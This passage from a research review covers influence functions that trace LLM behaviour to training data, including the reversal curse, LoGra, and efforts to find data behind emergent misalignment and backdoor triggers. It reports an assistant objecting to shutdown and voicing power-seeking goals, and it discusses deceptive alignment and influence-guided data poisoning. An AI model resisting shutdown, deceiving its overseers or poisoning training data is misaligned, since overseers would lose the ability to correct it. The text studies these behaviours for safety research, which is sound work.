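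Other queries followed the same pattern. For an arithmetic problem about selling clips, the smallest model's results included a legal text about the clips on an elevator cable, while the largest model's top result was a worked trigonometry problem. For a binary search program with meaningless variable names, one of the largest model's top results was a binary search in another programming language. The models differed less on simple facts, since even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

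Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, then measured the influence of the ten English sequences that had scored highest for the original. These sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. In his talk, Grosse described their influence as equally strong across languages in the largest model.

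Much of the evidence for more abstract generalization consists of examples that the researchers selected and interpreted, so they also asked crowdworkers to describe the top six sequences for each of seven queries. The workers found most of the sequences relevant, with clear exceptions. For a query about the first US president, they reported that only two of the largest model's six sequences identified George Washington as the first president, and that another of the six was about the television series *Doctor Who*.

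### Where in the network influence lies

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each influence score is a sum with one term per layer. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence averaged over 50 queries was spread almost evenly across the lower, middle and upper layers, but it was less even for individual queries. Influence on simple facts and famous quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, near the output, while influence on arithmetic, code and translation was concentrated in the middle layers.

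Grosse and colleagues then ranked sequences by their influence in one third of the layers at a time. For the inflation query, the top passages for the lower and upper layers discussed the Consumer Price Index. The top passage for the middle layers covered trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence without mentioning the index. Other queries also tended to show the most abstract links in the middle layers. Earlier studies had often used only the last layer to save computation, an approach that would miss many of these links. Because the scores cover only MLP weights, they do not show whether attention weights follow the same pattern.

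### Imitation or planning?

An assistant that objects to being shut down might be imitating characters from its training data, or it might be planning to survive as a step towards some other goal. Grosse and colleagues compared these explanations using the shutdown query and two others in which the assistant played a dangerous AI. In one it proposed making paperclips until resources ran out, and in the other it said its goal was to gain power and resources.

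In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences for the shutdown query were largely science fiction about machines that behave like people. For the other two queries, they were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many of the paperclip results discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal to disastrous lengths. Grosse and colleagues inferred that the assistant was imitating its training text about such machines, though more abstractly than by copying sentences. Grosse added in his talk that the same question about staplers did not produce this sort of response, which also fits imitation.

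The researchers found no complex plans in the top sequences, though they would have expected some if the responses had come from planning. They call this only weak evidence against planning. A model might learn to plan from many texts that each have too little influence to reach the top of the list. The researchers also searched only part of the corpus, which further weakens the evidence. They favour imitation mainly because it is the simpler explanation and fits the sequences they found.

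The study also did not cover fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The assistant in these conversations was a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four that Grosse and colleagues analysed. Their results therefore bear on why a pretrained model might produce such a reply at all, but do not explain why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

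### Word order

The most influential training sequences for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the presidency before the name. This could be because that order is more common in the training data. To test this, the researchers wrote new sequences about an invented person and measured how much each one influenced the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff".

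Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last, and removing the name reduced the influence to almost zero. The reversed sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", had a smaller but noticeable influence. However, deleting the words about the presidency did not change that influence. The effect came from the name alone, so the reversed sentence had not strengthened the link between the office and the person.

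Order mattered in the same way for translation. The query was an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation. One training sequence had an influence of 0.116 when each English sentence came before its translation, but only 0.030 when the order was reversed. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English sentences contributed little in the reversed version. Grosse and colleagues report larger drops, of at least a factor of ten, for the top sequences they reversed.

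They suggest this happens because a transformer represents the words it has already read in its lower layers and works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. Training on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" teaches the upper layers to produce the name. In the reversed sentence, the name comes first, so the lower layers represent it and the upper layers learn to predict the office. Since layers do not share weights, an update to one set does not directly change the other.

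This result might have been an artefact of the method. Influence functions describe small changes around the trained model, and real training could link the two orders through larger changes that the formula misses. Checking this requires training a model on facts in one order and testing it in the other.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported such a test in *The Reversal Curse*, the month after the influence study appeared. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as which fictional composer wrote a certain work. The largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts when both training and prompt put the description first, and the right description for 50.0% when both put the name first. When the prompt reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

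The models trained with the name before the description had not even partly learned the reverse. When prompted with the description, they gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models and extra paraphrases did not help. But a model could reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt, so the failure was in what it learned from training.

Berglund and colleagues cite the influence results as further evidence for the reversal curse. They fine-tuned real models, but on synthetic facts. Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models, but relied on a series of approximations and on models that outsiders could not examine. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it unlikely that the word-order effect was only an artefact of influence functions.

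Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried an early remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on normal text and on the same text reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

It remained unclear whether models failed because of word order or because they had not learned how relations such as "father" and "son" correspond. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names in a statement does not always produce a valid reversal. Reversing "A is the father of B" also requires changing the relation, as in "B is the son of A".

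Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations by training small models on invented family facts. After learning that A is the father of B, a model might be asked "Who is the son of A?". This question requires the inverse relation, but A still comes first and the model still has to predict B. With suitable training data, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Their accuracy fell sharply when the names had to appear in the opposite order. Diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to right, did not show this drop. Zhu and colleagues concluded that word order was the main cause of the failures.

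In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what changes inside a model that can reverse facts. Ordinary next-word training gave close to 0% accuracy on reversed facts, even though the models had seen most other facts in both directions. Training models to fill in hidden words worked much better, reaching 86.4% accuracy on the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' study in a model that reads text in both directions and 45.0% in a left-to-right model. Accuracy fell to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

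Even in the successful models, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple classifier also had trouble distinguishing pairs made of a fact and its reverse from some other pairs of facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models store the two directions separately instead of learning one fact that works both ways, though they do not rule out a more complex link. Separate storage is consistent with the mechanism Grosse and colleagues proposed, but the experiments did not test the Grosse team's claim about lower and upper layers.

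## What can tracing behaviour to training data offer AI safety?

For word order, influence estimates suggested something about how models learn, and fine-tuning experiments then confirmed it. Grosse hopes to study behaviour that matters for safety in the same way. His talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, began with the problem that a model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it works. In the extreme case, a model could be deceptively aligned and answer in order to persuade people that it has certain desires or lacks certain abilities, and more answers from the same model would not settle whether it was doing so.

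Influence functions provide a different kind of evidence because they compare gradients, which depend on the model's weights as well as its words. For the assistant that objected to being shut down, they gave weak evidence that it was imitating rather than planning. That assistant could not prevent a shutdown, but Grosse is concerned that whatever a model writes becomes part of the text it reasons from, so a stated wish to keep running could affect what it does later, when it may be able to act.

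Attribution might also identify the data that produced an unwanted behaviour, especially in fine-tuning. Grosse said that if language models began to scheme against people, it would probably be an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective. Anthropic gave a similar reason for wanting to extend the work to fine-tuning, which its alignment methods require.

Another hope is that attribution will complement mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain a network's computation starting from individual units and small circuits. These are hard to connect to behaviour such as role-playing, which appears only in large models. Influence functions start from the behaviour. Grosse proposes finding which weight matrices the most influential sequences change, then looking there for the circuits involved. The 2023 study located influence in particular layers and tokens, but not in circuits.

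In that study, Grosse, Bae and their colleagues argue that managing the risks of language models requires visibility into how they work. Bae does not appear to have published safety views of his own.

### Kronfluence and LoGra

Bae's open-source package Kronfluence computes influence scores with K-FAC or EK-FAC. According to its GitHub page, it supports linear and convolutional layers. Its PyPI page lists it as a research repository with no stable release yet. Its users include William Dai and colleagues, whose study of grammar appears below.

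In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Kronfluence with three other libraries, including their own. Kronfluence can divide work among several processors and score individual tokens. But it does not compress gradients or store training gradients for reuse, so each new batch of queries needs another pass through the training data.

That pass is expensive. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus often costs more than a million dollars. Bae co-wrote the paper, which set out to make influence functions practical for large models and their datasets. Part of the motivation was that the people who supply training data often go uncredited. Its method, LoGra, compresses each training gradient to a short vector and saves it. If $P$ is the matrix that does the compressing, $g_q$ the query's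 gradient and $g_m$ the training example's, the influence score becomes

$$(P g_q)^\top (P H P^\top)^{-1} (P g_m)$$

A new query then needs only its own gradient and a comparison with the saved vectors.

The difficulty is the size of $P$. For a model with 8 billion parameters and vectors of about 4,000 numbers, an ordinary $P$ would fill 128 terabytes. LoGra reduces this to about one gigabyte by using the same structure as K-FAC. In a linear layer, one token's gradient is the Kronecker product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient at its output $s$. If $P$ is also a Kronecker product, of a matrix $P_a$ for inputs and a matrix $P_s$ for outputs, then

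$$(P_a \otimes P_s)(a \otimes s) = (P_a a) \otimes (P_s s)$$

LoGra can therefore shorten $a$ and $s$ separately and multiply the results, without forming the full gradient. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, shortening each side to 64 numbers gives a compressed gradient with 4,096 entries instead of 4 million. The two matrices that do the shortening have 320,000 entries in total, whereas a single unstructured matrix would have about 16 billion.

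Compression loses information, but Choe and colleagues point out that damping already has a similar effect. Damping with strength $\lambda$ multiplies the contribution to the score from a direction with curvature $\sigma$ by $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$, which is close to zero when $\sigma$ is small compared with $\lambda$. One version of LoGra uses K-FAC to find the directions of highest curvature and drops the rest.

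LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC influence functions and used a fifth of the GPU memory on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a billion tokens of text. In retraining tests on small models, its accuracy was competitive with methods that require more compute. It still needs one full pass through the data, and pretraining corpora now contain trillions of tokens.

### Memorized answers and learned procedures

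When a model passes a test of some ability, evaluators need to know whether it learned the skill or memorized the answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, including Bae, investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems.

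The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Answers to the maths problems appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Missing data doesn't fully explain this, because a search found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in documents ranked below the top 500.

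The influential documents more often showed how to solve that type of problem. When the model had to calculate the slope of a line, documents giving the method in code or algebra ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document's influence on one slope problem also predicted its influence on the others, while most factual questions had different influential documents.

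Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on maths documents too rare to appear in a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, but think this unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers. If dangerous skills develop in the same way, deleting documents that contain particular answers would leave the skill largely intact, though three easy maths tasks are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

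The researchers could not retrain the Command R models to check their rankings, so they tested the method on fine-tuning data. After they removed the 300 most influential passages from a small dataset and fine-tuned GPT-2 again, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 23.05, compared with 22.15 when they removed 300 random passages. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing influential examples also lowered the accuracy of its answers more than removing random ones did.

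In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained models from scratch, which gives stronger evidence on a smaller scale. They trained five language models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between "adults" and "themselves". For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences containing it, identified the 60,000 most influential sentences among the rest, and retrained without those 60,000.

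Removing the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing similar but randomly chosen sentences did, for every phenomenon and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy on the targeted phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. The largest drops came in constructions that the models had barely learned in the first place.

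### Finding the data behind an unwanted trait

An ordinary query is a particular piece of text, which is a poor match for a general trait such as flattery. The top results may share the query's wording and have nothing to do with the trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the text with a direction inside the model. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in a layer's activations along which a trait such as "evil" becomes stronger. Concept Influence measures how far the activations $a_\ell(x)$ for a test input $x$ point that way, and uses the gradient of this quantity in place of the query's gradient:

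$$f_v(x) = v^\top a_\ell(x)$$

Kowal and colleagues tested it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They used four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, and mixed each with an equal amount of harmless data. They then removed the examples each method ranked highest, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the result for evil or flattery. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Concept Influence reduced evil the most in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all four datasets.

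However, much simpler methods did nearly as well. One of them takes the dot product of $v$ with each training example's activations and needs no gradients or Hessian. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions and 1,170 for Concept Influence. When researchers already have a good direction for the trait, influence functions may add little to the search.

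The unwanted behaviour of a fine-tuned model may also come from its pretraining. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended the formula to cover both stages. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values, and in the two models they checked, the change was at most 8% of the size of the original weights. They then score a pretraining example $z$ by

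$$\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta_{\text{pt}})$$

where "pt" and "ft" mark the pretrained and fine-tuned models and $\alpha$ sets how strongly fine-tuning stays near its starting point. The right-hand half estimates how the example shifted the pretrained parameters, and the left-hand half how that shift carries over to the fine-tuned model's answer.

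This version beat the single-stage formula at low damping on a test of tracing facts to their source sentences in a 560-million-parameter model, though it was still far from finding every source. Bao and colleagues also asked a 3-billion-parameter assistant where fortune cookies come from, and it answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article they found said that the cookies are not a tradition in China and described a similar cookie made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article was on the right subject but contradicted the answer, so it doesn't explain the model's mistake.

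It is unclear whether any developer used attribution on a deployed model in 2025 or 2026. The closest documented case is the 2024 study of Command R, in which Cohere researchers examined their own company's models. For the larger model, they traced an intermediate version that Cohere trained further before release.

### Do high scores pick out the right data?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. In one test, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, which made the models comply with about 90% of harmful requests. They then checked how often the training example ranked as most influential on a harmful reply was itself harmful.

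With Llama 2, influence functions identified harmful training examples 0.3% of the time using LiSSA, an iterative method, and 7.3% using DataInf, a faster approximation. The simpler method of looking for training examples with similar internal representations succeeded 97.7% of the time. Influence functions improved to between 92.5% and 95% when half the examples were harmful. They could also find examples containing a hidden trigger for bad behaviour when the dataset had only one trigger, but their accuracy fell to between 16% and 43% when it had five.

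Random selection would have found a harmful example 8% of the time, so LiSSA's 0.3% suggests a systematic bias and not just noise. A few harmless examples with very large gradients could cause this bias by ranking highly for every query. Ruis et al. and Dai et al. both rescaled their scores to limit this problem.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures, and these have different targets:

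- **Approximation error.** Their models had few trainable parameters and low curvature, so damping swamped the Hessian and the scores became almost the same as plain gradient dot products. This is a criticism of the approximation. They did not test EK-FAC, although Bao and colleagues found the same effect with it when damping was high.
- **Uncertain convergence.** Fine-tuning may not reach a minimum. This is a problem for the classical theory, but the PBRF already allows for training that stops early.
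- **Parameters and behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moved the parameters by about the same distance, with very different effects on safety. Li and colleagues regard this as the most fundamental problem. But influence functions also depend on the direction of the movement, since they take its dot product with the query's gradient, so equal distances do not count against the theory.

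The practical criticism is harder to answer. A similarity search was simpler than the influence methods it was tested against, and far more accurate at finding harmful examples in a small fine-tuning set.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on pretraining. They identified every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about two named things, then trained one model with those sentences and another without them. They kept only the test questions that the model trained with the sentences got right and the other got wrong. The sentences had evidently made the difference on these questions, so influence functions ought to rank them highly.

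The influence methods' success depended heavily on the property being traced. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the same construction. The best figure was 51% for two other constructions, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% and 26% for facts in two different corpora. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, but BM25, a standard keyword search, found reflexives perfectly.

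Many of the other results were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but could help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% named both. Some of these may be errors. Rescaling the scores also favoured very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", as a side effect.

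This mainly undermines the common practice of reading an influence function's top results as a list of places where the model saw the thing in question. It is weaker evidence about whether the scores are wrong. Dai and colleagues found that for the five constructions common enough to test, removing 60,000 influential sentences without the construction did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences with it. A sentence can therefore matter a great deal without containing the construction. Both studies used small models, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each of theirs only once, so some of the differences may be noise.

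### From finding data to changing behaviour

Even a correct ranking of training examples by influence may not tell a developer how to fix a model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples with the most positive and most negative influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses while keeping the instructions, then retrained the model.

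In four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, deleting or doubling training examples had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Weighting the examples differently did not help. Rewriting the responses in the examples to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

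They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on one safety benchmark, where a higher score is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.792.

| Change to the selected examples | Most positive influence | Most negative influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
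| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly helped most gave the same score as deleting those that supposedly did the most harm. Choosing examples by influence clearly helped when the aim was to encourage refusal. When the aim was to discourage it, random examples worked about as well on this benchmark, though not on most others. As the model became safer, it also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

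The contrast probably arises because many examples teach the same behaviour. If a developer deletes some, the rest still teach it, whereas a rewritten example pushes the model the other way. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting the examples with the most negative estimated influence reversed that influence. Their results count against using a formula for tiny changes in an example's weight to predict the effect of deletion in ordinary fine-tuning. Deletion did work for Kowal and colleagues, but half of their training data was bad by design, so deleting it removed most of the source of the behaviour.

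Influence estimates can also guide data poisoning. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used them to make subtle edits to 100 of 45,000 training images, which raised the probability that a classifier would give a test image a wrong label they had chosen.
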